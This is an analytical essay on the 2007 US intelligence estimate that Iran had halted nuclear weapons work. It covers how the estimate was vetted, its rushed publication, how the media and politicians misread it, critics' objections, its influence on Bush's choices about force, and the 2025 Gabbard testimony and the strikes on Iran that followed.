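The main worry was that Iran had staged the evidence. President Bush's advisers raised this possibility, and Fingar recalled several weeks of challenge from an openly skeptical White House. Baker and Linzer described a "red team" of analysts assigned to find out whether the information could be fake. The team worked out how many people the deception would have required, how they would have carried it out and when they would have had to set it up. Fingar told Bruno that three different teams ran counterintelligence checks and that all of them ruled out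 "orchestrated disinformation". The hoax would also have been a strange one, because to persuade the Americans that it had ended a weapons program, Iran would have had to fake evidence of a program it had always denied having.

A test for deception cannot show how much the speakers knew. An officer might sincerely complain that his project had been closed and not know about another one in a different ministry. Fingar seems to have had roughly this concern. He told Porter in 2012 that he had dissented from high confidence that the halt covered every part of the program, because he "did not think we had enough specific information". His dissent appears in the key judgments as the National Intelligence Council's moderate confidence.

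The agencies also applied several checks that they had introduced or tightened after the Iraq estimate:

- **Source reviews.** In 2002 different agencies had given different weight to the same sources. This time the agencies that collected the intelligence had to review formally every source of theirs that the analysts used. Under a new directive, footnotes also had to record how reliable a source was. The obvious limitation is that each collector was judging its own sources.
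- **Alternative hypotheses.** An annex set out other explanations of what the new information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities. It remains classified, so outsiders do not know which explanations the analysts considered or why they rejected them.
- **A tradecraft review.** Before the board met, Fingar had his Analytic Integrity and Standards Staff review the draft independently. The staff had not written the draft, but it worked for Fingar, who was responsible for the estimate.

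Treverton says the estimate was 140 pages long, as Fingar did in the interview with Bruno, but Fingar gave 120 in an essay for The American Interest. All three accounts mention about 1,500 source notes.

Hayden and his deputy, Stephen Kappes, also brought in the analysts and made them defend their data and conclusions. Hayden later said he had kept "two guys who wrote it for me" in his office for several full afternoons, telling them to prove it, and that they did. He was answering people who blamed Van Diepen and Fingar for the estimate, so he probably meant two CIA analysts who had done much of the drafting. Fingar held a similar session in late October or early November.

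All this checking left the analysts no time to reconsider Iran's intentions. Fingar acknowledged to Porter that the new information should have led to "a real deep rethink of intentions" and that the analysts never carried one out. The estimate had already been delayed several times, and he feared that members of Congress would see another delay as a cover-up by an administration bent on war. He had expected the analysts to consider, among other things, whether Iran wanted to rejoin the community of nations and whether the halt had anything to do with Saddam Hussein.

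The analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work mainly because of international pressure. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, objected that by the fall of 2003 American forces had occupied Afghanistan and overthrown Saddam, so Iran's leaders might well have decided that restraint was essential. "Pressure" could include the fear of invasion, but diplomatic pressure and fear of invasion suggest very different policies. By Fingar's account, the analysts had not finished working out which mattered more, and that is awkward for a high-confidence judgment. They tested the evidence that Iran had stopped much more thoroughly than their explanation of why.

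### The meeting of 27 November

On 15 November intelligence officials gave Cheney, Hadley and other senior officials a preliminary briefing. The National Intelligence Board met on 27 November. McConnell had promised Congress the estimate by the end of the month.

According to Treverton, the agency heads began by explicitly deciding not to release the estimate or its key judgments. McConnell had set this as general policy in a memorandum of 24 October and had told journalists the same two weeks before the meeting. The board therefore reviewed the text as a secret document for senior officials who already knew the subject. The assumption that it would stay secret was somewhat surprising, since Congress had also asked for an unclassified summary.

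The board's other important choice was the order of the judgments. Its members thought the draft mostly reconfirmed earlier estimates, and the halt was the one significant exception. They put the halt first because they considered it so important, and followed it immediately with the judgment that Iran was at a minimum keeping its options open. A directive on analytic standards, in force since June, also encouraged analysts to draw attention to changed judgments.

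This order made sense for the intended readers, because an official who has read the 2005 assessment and knows that Iran is still enriching uranium mostly needs to learn what has changed. Readers without that background need it first. Fingar told Bruno that if the agencies had expected publication, they would have kept the same judgments but explained that a bomb requires fissile material, which Iran was still working to produce, and that only the work on the device had stopped.

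Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer who had taken part in the 2001 and 2005 assessments, believed the order of the judgments affected how people saw the estimate. In Brookings' *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate and Intelligence Assessment Capabilities* (2007), the transcript of a discussion held that December, he imagined the same judgments in a different order, starting with the agencies' reaffirmation that Iran could probably make a weapon in the early to middle part of the next decade. He thought the halt would still have made headlines, and deserved to, but nobody would have called the estimate a major reversal.

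The analysts briefed Bush on 28 November. Within days the White House overruled the board and ordered the key judgments published.

### Did earlier analysts presume guilt?

Porter argues that the agencies' mistake began long before 2007. In his view, their analysts had reversed the burden of proof in the 2001 and 2005 assessments by assuming that Iran had a weapons program unless strong evidence showed otherwise.

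Porter contends that the same part of the CIA approached Iraq and Iran in the same way. Its weapons analysts told a presidential commission that, given Iraq's history of deception, only specific information from a "well-placed reliable human source" would have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. In Iran's case, for example, Western agencies in the early 1990s intercepted orders for equipment that could be used in enrichment. The orders came from a university in Tehran but bore the telex number of a research center with ties to the defense ministry, and analysts took them as evidence of a military program. In 2007 and 2008 Iran gave the IAEA documents showing that the center's head, a professor at the university, had bought the items for the university's academic departments, and inspectors found the equipment in use there.

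Pillar told Porter that technical specialists dominated the 2001 estimate and even wrote the section on Iran's intentions, where the conclusion was "a matter of inference, not direct evidence". Regional analysts, including Pillar, believed that Iran was hedging, meaning that it wanted the ability to build a weapon but had not decided whether to build one. The two sides bargained over the order of the sentences, and the specialists' sentences went first. Much the same happened in 2005, when the specialists also had the laptop documents.

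The June 2007 draft fits this account well. The judgment stayed the same through three years without new evidence of weapons work and changed only because of intercepted conversations. Fingar, who had no reason to help Porter's case, told Porter that people who worked on stopping proliferation tended "to see malign intentions". Fingar's (2009) Stanford lecture, *Reducing Uncertainty*, describes a more general tendency among intelligence agencies to overstate their findings, partly to get attention and partly to avoid being accused of failing to give warning.

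Porter also doubts that Iran had a weapons program at all, but his case for this is weaker. He argues that the laptop documents were forgeries, citing technical errors in them and a former German official who said they came from a member of an armed Iranian opposition group. He finds it suspicious that officials revealed so much about the sources of the 2007 intelligence but so little of its content. Baker and Linzer did, however, report the complaints about the shutdown, which were part of that content. Porter also reads Fingar's dissent as a sign that the intercepts did not refer to a government program. He reasons that Fingar would otherwise not have doubted that the halt covered everything. That does not follow, because a government can close one project and keep another.

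Pillar, Porter's most important witness, drew a different conclusion in December 2007. He said at Brookings that the agencies evidently had new information that secret design work had taken place, and he called Iran's claim to a purely civilian program "a lie". He added that the 2005 text contained no judgment on whether a secret weapons design program was under way, because the agencies did not know enough to make one. So Porter argues persuasively that analysts inferred Iran's intentions too confidently from its capabilities, but his case that they invented the program is much weaker.

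### Did the authors want to prevent a war?

Critics on the other side accused the analysts of being too willing to believe that Iran had stopped. Hayden recalled Douglas Feith, a former undersecretary of defense, and others blaming Van Diepen and Fingar. An editorial in The New York Sun dismissed the finding as the work of the "same intelligence bureaucrats" who had failed to foresee the attacks of September 11. According to the Arms Control Association, in *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010), many critics attacked the authors' motives. John Bolton, the former ambassador to the United Nations, argued more carefully that the agencies had either meant the estimate's first sentence to restrain the administration, which was improper, or failed to see how explosive it was, which was incompetent.

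Fingar replied in The American Interest that preventing the use of force "was never an objective or even a consideration". He pointed out that the critics had seen at most a short summary and had attacked individuals, himself included, more than the analysis. He also argued that an estimate was hard to slant because anyone who tried would have to capture several agencies that reported to different cabinet secretaries.

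He also cited an annual survey that asked about 20,000 analysts whether they had experienced or knew of political pressure to change a judgment. It typically produced fewer than a dozen reports, none of a successful attempt. But the survey does not answer the charge, because it covered outside pressure on analysts, while Bolton and the others suspected the analysts' own opinions.

The dissent is better evidence. If Fingar had been trying to rule out military action, he would have wanted the strongest possible statement that the program had stopped. But he argued for a lower grade than most of the agencies gave. Hayden, a Bush appointee, also questioned the analysts himself and later defended them. Van Diepen has since published his own reassessment of the estimate in *The 2007 Iran Nuclear Estimate Revisited*, a collection edited by Jervis and Wirtz (2022).

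Pillar could not rule out that some analysts were glad to see the military option recede, but he did not believe they had set out to remove it. He thought that trying to steer policy would have been unprofessional, and that the estimate was a crude way to do it, since it also damaged diplomacy that most of them presumably supported. He blamed "institutional defensiveness". After Iraq the agencies wanted to look independent and, even more, to show they could question their own assumptions. He had never before seen a scope note like this one, in which the analysts stated in bold type that they did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. If Pillar is right, Bolton's second possibility is closer to the truth than his first, although the analysts' mistake was about how the public would read a text they expected to stay secret.

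The suspicion of bias has more support on the judgment that Iran had yielded to international pressure, the part of the analysis that Fingar admitted he had not had time to finish. The estimate's intended message to policymakers depended on that judgment. In his Stanford lecture, Fingar said the message was that they did not have much time but appeared to have a diplomatic option. Before the estimate, he said, the agencies and many others had believed that only force could stop Iran.

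## The release and its first reading in the United States

Most Americans who heard about the estimate in December 2007 took it to mean that Iran had stopped working on nuclear weapons, a simpler message than Fingar intended. The analysts had written for officials who already knew the subject, but the government published the key judgments five days after President Bush received the estimate.

### Why the White House published

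On the day of the release, Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* quoted Washington Post reporting that McConnell had decided in the autumn to keep key judgments secret because he did not want young analysts writing with a public or political debate in mind. A senior intelligence official added that earlier releases, on Iraq's weapons and on terrorism, had led people to misunderstand the underlying evidence.

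Bush set this policy aside over the weekend of 1 and 2 December. The people involved have given several reasons:

- The agencies had repeatedly stated the old view in public. As late as February 2007, McConnell had told a Senate panel that Iran "seeks to develop nuclear weapons".
- American diplomats had used the old view to win support abroad. Fingar wrote in The American Interest that the White House felt obliged to tell other governments about the change, which he thought commendable.
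- Members of Congress would compare the new estimate with the 2005 one. Hadley expected them to accuse the administration of withholding information if it published nothing.
- The finding would probably leak. "Everything leaks," Vice President Cheney told Politico two days after the release. Bush wrote in his memoir that he disliked the idea of publishing but wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts".

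The public testimony is a better reason for a public correction than the duty to other governments, since the government could have told its allies privately. Fear of a leak probably explains the hurry.

The agency heads decided on 27 November to keep the estimate secret, but the White House overruled them. Many critics nevertheless assumed that the agencies had chosen to publish it. Kerr's official statement encouraged this assumption, because he wrote that "we felt it was important to release this information" and did not mention the president. Kissinger, in *Misreading the Iran Report*, quoted that passage as a sign that intelligence officers were turning into public advocates. Pielke (2007), in *Chutzpah*, a critical blog post, quoted a Los Angeles Times report in which Bolton accused the intelligence services of trying to influence policy by releasing the assessment. FPRI's *Policy Disruption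 by NIE* (2008), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, included the timing among the signs of a "guerrilla campaign" by analysts against the president.

### Why nobody rewrote it

Hadley later described the affair to Treverton as "a Greek tragedy". By his account, McConnell first said that the estimate could not become public. When the White House insisted, McConnell returned the text with only tiny changes in wording, because the agency heads had already approved it. Hadley felt that he could not rewrite it either, because Congress had the classified version and any difference between that and the public version would have revived the charge of manipulation. He thought the agencies would have written the key judgments "very differently" if they had known from the start that the public would read them.

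Fingar explained in The American Interest that the agencies also had a new rule for public versions of estimates. They could remove sensitive information, but they could not replace it with anything not in the original, and they had to show dissenting views. The rule was a response to the 2002 paper on Iraq, which had left out the dissents. It sensibly guarded against officials who wanted to make a finding sound firmer. In this case it also kept the agencies from adding a sentence explaining that enrichment, which Iran was continuing, would determine how soon it could have a bomb.

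Hadley's account is persuasive about the text itself, but the administration could still have published a plain explanation alongside it, though the agencies had only a weekend to agree on one. Treverton wrote that the quick release ruined any plan for a careful introduction. He also doubted that secrecy would have worked, because the opening clause would almost surely have leaked, and officials would then have had to answer questions about a document they could not discuss.

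### The briefings of 3 and 4 December

McConnell was away on a long-planned trip, so Kerr briefed reporters on the Monday afternoon with Fingar, Van Diepen and Hayden. Fingar expected the reporters to stress that the agencies were now more confident that Iran had run a secret program and had lied about it, and that their judgment of when Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon had not changed.

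Hadley took over at 3:35 p.m. and also began with the secret program. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007), he admitted that the key judgments were "a little difficult to sort through". He reported the high confidence in the halt, the moderate confidence about mid-2007, the uncertainty about Iran's intentions and the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open. He called weapons-grade uranium "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part of a bomb program that takes longest. His summary was fair, but it left out a major caveat, that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the whole program had stopped. He read out the footnote defining "nuclear weapons program" only after a reporter asked how far the program had got.

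The reporters mostly wanted to know why the government had been wrong. Hadley denied that it had been, since Iran had had a weapons program. His reply covered the years before autumn 2003, but in May 2005 the agencies had described Iran as "currently" determined to develop nuclear weapons. By the new account, the weapons work had ended more than a year before that.

Reporters also asked about Bush's 17 October remark that linked stopping Iran's nuclear progress to avoiding "World War III". Hadley at first seemed to say that intelligence officials had told Bush to "stand down" while they checked the new information. After someone passed him a note, he corrected himself and said they had told Bush only that the information was interesting and would take time to assess.

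Bush gave his own account the next morning, in the White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2007). He said McConnell had told him in August that there was new information but not what it was, and Bush had learned of the finding only the week before. He called the estimate "a warning signal" because Iran had hidden a weapons program once and could do so again, and anything it learned from enriching uranium openly could help a hidden program. "Iran was dangerous, Iran is dangerous, and Iran will be dangerous," he said, if it had the knowledge to make a nuclear weapon.

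Much of this argument follows from the key judgments, in which the analysts listed enrichment among the capabilities Iran could apply to weapons. But Bush, who was trying to keep attention on the danger, left out the confidence levels and stated the reassuring part more firmly than his analysts had. "We know they had a program," he said. "We know the program is halted." The agencies had written on their page of definitions that their judgments were not knowledge, and they had only moderate confidence that the program was still halted in mid-2007.

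One reporter pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid a country to know how to enrich uranium, and asked whether Bush was setting a different standard for Iran. Bush replied that Iran had concealed its program and defied the agreement it had signed, so other countries could not rely on its word. He was treating the estimate as evidence that Iran had broken its agreement, a conclusion the analysts had not drawn.

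Bush and Hadley were still explaining the estimate in January 2008. In Iran Watch's excerpts from the *Joint Press Conference with Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert* (2008), Bush conceded that it had "sent the signal to some" that the United States no longer saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a serious problem. The next day, in Iran Watch's *Press Briefing by Stephen Hadley on Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process* (2008), Hadley repeated that Iran had been a threat before the estimate and still was.

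### What the headlines kept

The opening sentence of the key judgments gives the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons work first, followed by the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open. Headlines reported the halt and left out the judgment about Iran's options.

Mazzetti (2007), in *U.S. Finds Iran Halted Its Nuclear Arms Effort in 2003*, reported the story for The New York Times, and Linzer and Warrick (2007), in *US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003*, for The Washington Post. Neither headline is wrong, and both papers made clear that the halt concerned weapons. But "finds" is firmer than the agencies' "judge", and neither headline includes a grade of confidence. Mazzetti's first sentence also states flatly that the program "remains frozen", though he reported a few lines later that Iran was likely to keep its options open.

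Other journalists lost the word "weapons", which did more damage:

- Mother Jones quoted judgment A on the day of the release and twice printed "nuclear program" where the analysts had written "nuclear weapons program".
- OODA Loop's *Iran New US Estimate Assesses Nuclear Capabilities* (2007), a summary for security professionals, listed among its highlights that Iran "halted its nuclear program in 2003". The full wording appears a few lines below.
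- A reporter at Bush's press conference used the same shortened phrase in a question.
- In Fox News' *Debunking NIE*, a television segment, one of the hosts told viewers that Iran had "halted its program".
- A CNN correspondent reported that Iran had abandoned its "nuclear ambitions" in 2003. This appears in CNN's *President Bush Under Fire Over Iran* (2007), the transcript of a program broadcast on 4 December.

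Without the word "weapons", the statement is false, because Iran was operating about 3,000 centrifuges at the time and the Security Council had imposed sanctions over them. The CNN version is further from the text, since the analysts had written that they did not know whether Iran intended to develop nuclear weapons. All of these errors made the finding sound more reassuring than it was. Political preference may account for some of them, but "nuclear program" was also the more familiar phrase, and Mother Jones made its mistake while copying a sentence, even though its headline had the right words.

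Some early readings were more careful. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on the New U.S. Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2007), issued on 4 December, gave both the high confidence in the halt and the moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted, and noted that nobody knew how long the halt would last. By 5 December the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), an Air Force digest of press articles, had picked up a piece headed "The Thin Line Between Civilian And Military Nuclear Programs", so people following the story could have learned about the distinction in the footnote within two days.

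The Energy Department's doubt received less attention than the footnote. Neither Hadley nor Bush mentioned it, and CNN's viewers heard of it from Bolton, who said that "two agencies dissent from that conclusion". He overstated the disagreement, since both bodies accepted that the known work had stopped, but he did tell viewers that the agencies were not unanimous.

### The quarrel in Congress and on the campaign trail

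The release came a month before the first contests of the 2008 presidential election. The Democratic candidates met for a radio debate in Iowa the next day, and according to CNN, each of them criticized Bush. Barack Obama said that the administration should have stopped its "saber-rattling" and should never have started it. John Edwards accused Bush, Cheney and their allies of marching toward war. Joe Biden called the president untrustworthy and refused to believe that Bush had heard about new information in August and not followed it up. Former senator Mike Gravel said that "Iran is not a problem", a claim the key judgments did not support.

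The other candidates also used the finding against Hillary Clinton, who was leading the race. She had voted with 75 other senators for a non-binding resolution urging the government to label Iran's Revolutionary Guard a terrorist organization. Edwards argued that the vote had helped open the way to war. Clinton called this outlandish and claimed that the designation had already changed Iran's behavior. The estimate made any vote for a tough line on Iran look worse, though it had no bearing on whether the Guard supported terrorism.

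Republicans were in a more awkward position, because many of their voters favored military action and their own president's agencies had just weakened the case for it. Senator Lindsey Graham, who said he had believed that Iran had a "thirst" for nuclear weapons, complained that no one had told him to wait because new intelligence was coming in. Fingar has said that some senior people in the administration and Congress, though not many, heard weeks in advance that the judgment on weaponization might change. Graham may not have been among them.

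CNN's political analyst, Bill Schneider, thought the estimate had moved the campaign argument from war to the administration's competence and credibility. He cited a poll from the previous month, before the release, in which 70 percent of Americans opposed military action against Iran. Because of that timing, the figure cannot show whether Americans believed Iran had halted its program.

Outside the campaign, many people read the estimate as a change in the timetable. *A December Surprise on Iran Intelligence* (Bruno, 2007), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the council's president, Richard Haass, as saying that the estimate gave "more time for diplomacy". He may have been right politically, since an attack now looked much less likely. But the analysts had hardly moved their dates for when Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb, so by their reckoning diplomats had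 about as much time as before.

### Why was it the first sentence?

Two days after Bush's press conference, Bolton (2007) argued in *The Flaws in the Iran Report* that the agencies had written the headline finding in a way that guaranteed people would misread the whole estimate. In February he asked in The Wall Street Journal whether McConnell really thought the first sentence was the estimate's most important point and, if not, why it was first.

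The agencies' answer was that they had led with the halt because it was the main change since 2005. They had also tried to balance it with the second half of the sentence, but the press left that half out.

Treverton nevertheless concluded that Bolton's criticism was "overheated but not wrong". He found it hard to believe that the people responsible had not foreseen the effect of the opening clause, at least on Congress, even if it had stayed secret. Intelligence officers had used the first line for what was new, while most readers expect the most important point there.

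### Was the definition too narrow?

Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, collected the main criticisms for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He objected mainly that the analysts had defined the "nuclear weapons program" in a way that left out its most dangerous part. Valerie Lincy and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control called the definition "ludicrously narrow" in a New York Times opinion article, *In Iran We Trust?* (2007).

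Phillips argued that designing a bomb is the easy part of building one. American scientists were so sure of their uranium bomb design in 1945 that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without testing it. A.Q. Khan's network had given Iran instructions for machining highly enriched uranium into the hemispheres that form a weapon's core. So Iran might have stopped weapons work in 2003 because it already had a usable design and needed only the uranium.

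Parts of this criticism are inconsistent with the key judgments. Phillips wrote that the judgments do not discuss Iran's return to enrichment, but the analysts noted in judgment C that Iran had resumed it in January 2006. He also thought the analysts had accepted Iran's claim that enrichment was purely civilian. Their wording in the scope note was more guarded, describing some of Iran's nuclear activities as "at least partly civil", and they listed enrichment in judgment D as something Iran could use to make weapons.

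Fingar replied in The American Interest that the agencies never stated or implied that Iran's entire nuclear program had stopped. That is correct, but it depends on the qualification in the footnote. Kissinger pointed out that the analysts kept referring to the halt of the weapons program throughout the key judgments without repeating that qualification. It was also easy to misstate, as Kissinger himself did when he wrote that the halt applied only to the building of warheads. The footnote also covers secret uranium conversion and enrichment.

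The suggestion that Iran already had a design is harder to dismiss, because the analysts did not say publicly how far the work had progressed. If Iran had nearly finished by 2003, the halt was worth much less than if it had barely begun. Kissinger also complained about this omission. When a reporter asked about it on 3 December, Hadley referred the question to the intelligence agencies and noted that some of the material was still classified.

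Phillips was also right that the key judgments do not mention ballistic missiles. He argued that Iran's long-range missiles were too inaccurate to be worth the money unless they were meant to carry nuclear warheads. The National Intelligence Council had divided its work on Iran into three estimates, which may explain the omission, but readers of the key judgments could not have known that. Hadley and Bush both brought up missiles. Still, the missiles are evidence of what Iran might want to do later. They do not contradict the finding that it had stopped designing a warhead, and they fit well with the judgment that it was keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons.

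### Did the Iraq war cause the halt?

The analysts attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure "resulting from exposure of Iran's previously undeclared nuclear work". Kissinger thought the wars on Iran's borders were a more plausible cause and pointed out that the United States had justified invading Iraq by the need to remove weapons of mass destruction. Phillips agreed, and added that the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi had reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he gave up his weapons programs because he feared an American attack. Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official in 2003, wrote that the United States was then "nowhere near exerting any significant diplomatic pressure" on Iran.

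The estimate is weak on Iran's motives because the analysts had not finished thinking about them. The timing does not settle the matter either. Kissinger put the halt in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, but the analysts dated it to the fall, which suits his argument better. By then Saddam had fallen, but inspectors had also found enriched uranium and the IAEA Board had given Iran until the end of October to correct its failures, so either Saddam's fall or the pressure over inspections could explain the halt.

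Bolton is right about sanctions, which did not begin until December 2006, but the Board's deadline was surely a form of pressure. Emptywheel's *John Bolton Time Warp* (2007), a blog post, answered him by citing a former official's recollection that Iran's Foreign Ministry had sent Washington a detailed proposal in the spring of 2003. This suggests that Iran wanted to bargain but does not show why. A government that had just watched American troops take Baghdad would have had good reason to make an offer.

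Later events might help separate the two explanations. If fear of invasion had been the main cause, Iran should have felt freer to resume weapons work as American forces became bogged down in Iraq. It had resumed converting uranium by 2005, but the agencies had moderate confidence that weapons work was still halted in mid-2007. Kissinger suggested that Iran had not restarted weapons work because it found another secret program too risky after the old one was exposed, and that it would instead enrich uranium openly and add the warhead later. The analysts did not rule this out. They wrote under judgment E that they could not confidently judge whether Iran had already set deadlines or criteria for restarting.

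### How soon would anyone notice a restart?

Treverton recorded the objection that if the agencies had needed almost four years to discover that Iran had stopped its weapons work, they might need as long to discover a restart. He acknowledged that the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would detect one quickly.

The agencies' record does not support much optimism about detecting a restart, even if one should be easier to spot than a halt because people who resume a project have to meet, buy equipment and run tests. The analysts believed that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons from at least the late 1980s, yet Hadley said that before the new intelligence arrived the agencies had suspected the secret program but could not detect it. Phillips quoted an unnamed intelligence source who said that many CIA veterans feared the agency had lost some of its best sources in Iran in 2004.

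The analysts allowed to some extent for the chance that they would detect a restart late. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons work, and they made no claim about the months after mid-2007, although they used reporting up to the end of October. But a state with enough fissile material might take several months to a year or more to make a weapon. If the agencies were again years behind, they could learn of the restart after Iran had built the bomb.

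Discovering the design work late would have been less dangerous as long as Iran enriched uranium only at Natanz, where inspectors could watch. But the analysts thought Iran would probably enrich the uranium for a bomb at covert sites, in which case the agencies would have had to find the enrichment as well as the design work.

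## The finding in American decisions about using force

In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush complained that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had "no active nuclear weapons program". McGovern (2010), a former CIA analyst and harsh critic of Bush, quotes both passages in *Iran-Nuke NIE Stopped Bush on War* as evidence that the estimate stopped a war. In 2025 President Donald Trump's director of national intelligence gave him much the same judgment, but Trump called it wrong and bombed Iran.

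Bush remembered the finding as firmer than it was. The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons work by mid-2007, yet by his own account their judgment was enough to hold him back from using force.

The difficulty of persuading other people kept Bush from using force, since he does not seem to have become less worried himself. When a reporter asked on 4 December 2007 whether the finding took the military option off the table, Bush began his answer with Iran's efforts to enrich uranium, according to CNN's transcript. MPR News' *President Bush* (2007) reports that he said "nothing's changed" and that the estimate was a chance to rally other countries against Iran. The emptywheel blog post *Bush's Empire* (2008) quotes a Newsweek report that he "all but disowned the document" in private talks with Olmert in January 2008. The Iran Times quotes a passage of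 his memoir in which he says he told the Saudi king that he was as angry about the estimate as the Saudis were.

Commentators immediately judged that the finding had made an American attack on Iran less likely. On the day of the release, Slate (2007) put the chances of Bush bombing Iran at "nearly zero". In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2007), an analyst said military action appeared to be off the table "for the time being". A speaker at the Brookings Institution discussion that December agreed but thought a clash in the Persian Gulf could quickly make it an option again.

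### Did the estimate prevent a war?

The claim is true only if Bush would otherwise have ordered a strike. He did consider one. Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran* quotes him as writing that he directed the Pentagon to study what a strike to "stop the bomb clock, at least temporarily" would require. But he called force his "last resort" and wrote that he was trying to hold a coalition together to avoid a war. If that is right, the estimate deprived him of a threat that was useful in diplomacy but did not stop a planned attack.

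Memoirs are self-serving, and Bush had a reason to blame the analysts. Krieger's *Abbas was ready to back Olmert deal, Bush memoir says* reports that Bush regretted leaving office with the Iranian issue unresolved. But his defense secretary, Robert Gates, gives a similar account in his own memoir, *Duty*. According to the Iran Times (2014), Gates wrote that Cheney and others talked openly about using force against Iran before the end of the administration and that "Bush fortunately opposed such actions". Cheney told a television interviewer in 2009 that he had probably favored military action more than any of his colleagues. The newspaper's claim that Bush never considered attacking is too strong, since Bush describes asking for the study.

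Gates's arguments against a strike mostly did not depend on the estimate. He thought American troops were already overstretched in Iraq and Afghanistan. When Israel asked for weapons that would have let it attack Iran, he advised Bush to refuse, and Bush did. Gates thought his most effective argument was that Israeli aircraft would have to cross Iraq, which could endanger everything the United States had achieved there. IranWire quotes his written advice to Bush in 2008 that an American or Israeli attack would "guarantee that the Iranians will develop nuclear weapons". Gates evidently thought the question of whether to attack was still open months after the estimate.

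A review of *Duty*, Robert Gates's memoir, published by the CIA quotes him as calling the estimate a "self-inflicted, grievous blow" and saying that no other estimate in his career had done more harm to American security and diplomatic efforts. Gates was one of the administration's main opponents of a strike, but he thought the estimate weakened the pressure on Iran that he preferred to war.

McGovern weakens the claim in his own headline by arguing that the administration might well have gone to war anyway if Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and William Fallon, the commander for the Middle East, had not opposed it. If the military's objections were enough to prevent a war, the estimate was not needed to prevent it.

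Fingar has been cautious about claiming that the estimate restrained Bush. "If it had that effect, I'm glad it did," he wrote in The American Interest, but he thought the critics were probably wrong about what senior officials had wanted to do. He is even more skeptical that the 2002 estimate on Iraq had any influence. By his account, Bush had decided on that war before the analysts wrote it, and almost no senior official read it. Fingar has an interest in denying that his analysts restrained a president, but Gates, who had no wish to protect them, shares his view.

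An American strike was already unlikely, and the estimate probably made one very hard for Bush to defend in public. But Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes Howard Berman, then the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that neither the administration nor Congress "paid it much attention". Berman may have been right about Congress, but his remark is hard to reconcile with Bush's anger.

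### Trump and the 2025 judgment

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". She added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program that he suspended in 2003", a statement that derives directly from the 2007 finding. She gave no confidence level. She also warned that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly and that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons". News coverage often left out these two warnings, but FactCheck.org printed the whole passage in *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*.

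Israel attacked Iran in June. On 17 June a reporter asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied. "I think they were very close to having one." Three days later he said that his intelligence community was wrong. Gabbard insisted that she and the president agreed, and an official in her office explained that a country could be very close to a bomb without building one. Vice President JD Vance said instead that a lot had changed since March. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that, as of the previous week, the agencies still assessed that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

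The official in Gabbard's office had a point, because "close" can refer to the time Iran needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb or the time it needs to build the bomb itself. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had told senators on 10 June that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a week and enough for up to ten in three weeks. Kimball said that Iran would then need several more months to build a crude device, and longer to build one that would fit on a missile.

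Enrichment had been the slow step in 2007, but it now took less time than the work on the device. A president could therefore learn much more about timing from a finding that Iran was not doing that work than in 2007, although the finding affected the decision about using force far less.

Trump gave no evidence for his view in these exchanges, though he may have relied on another government's. *Intelligence, Strategy, and the Israeli-Iranian War* (Rovner, 2025) warned on 20 June that Israel was again using intelligence to win American support, and that the White House was more likely to join the war if it took that intelligence at face value. Two days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

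### The low-confidence damage report

Within hours Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. Just Security noted that the intelligence agencies had not yet released any formal assessment. On 24 June officials leaked a preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm. According to NPR's *Pentagon chief* (2025), the DIA relied on information available a day and a half after the attack, described the damage as "limited", and said the strikes might have delayed Iran by only a few months.

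Reporters worked from what anonymous officials had told them, so the best evidence of the report's grade comes from the agency itself and from Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary:

- The DIA called its report a "preliminary, low confidence assessment" in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Hegseth slams media over leaked Iran damage assessment*.
- Hegseth had used the words "preliminary" and "low confidence" by 25 June, according to Fortune. The next day he said that the document described itself as a "preliminary, low-confidence report that will continue to be refined".
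- He added, in the transcript Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, that other agencies had not coordinated on the report, that it admitted gaps in its information, and that it depended on several "linchpin assumptions". It also said that a proper assessment would take weeks.

Hegseth stated the grade accurately, and the DIA confirmed it. He also told reporters that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned him that first reports are "almost always wrong", according to Good Morning America (2025).

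Trump was less consistent. *Trump says early report on damage to Iran's nuclear program was inconclusive* (Lonsdorf and Shivaram, 2025) reported that he called the intelligence inconclusive but still believed the damage was severe. Calling it inconclusive was a reasonable reading of a low grade. But low confidence is a reason to wait for more information, and it doesn't support the opposite judgment.

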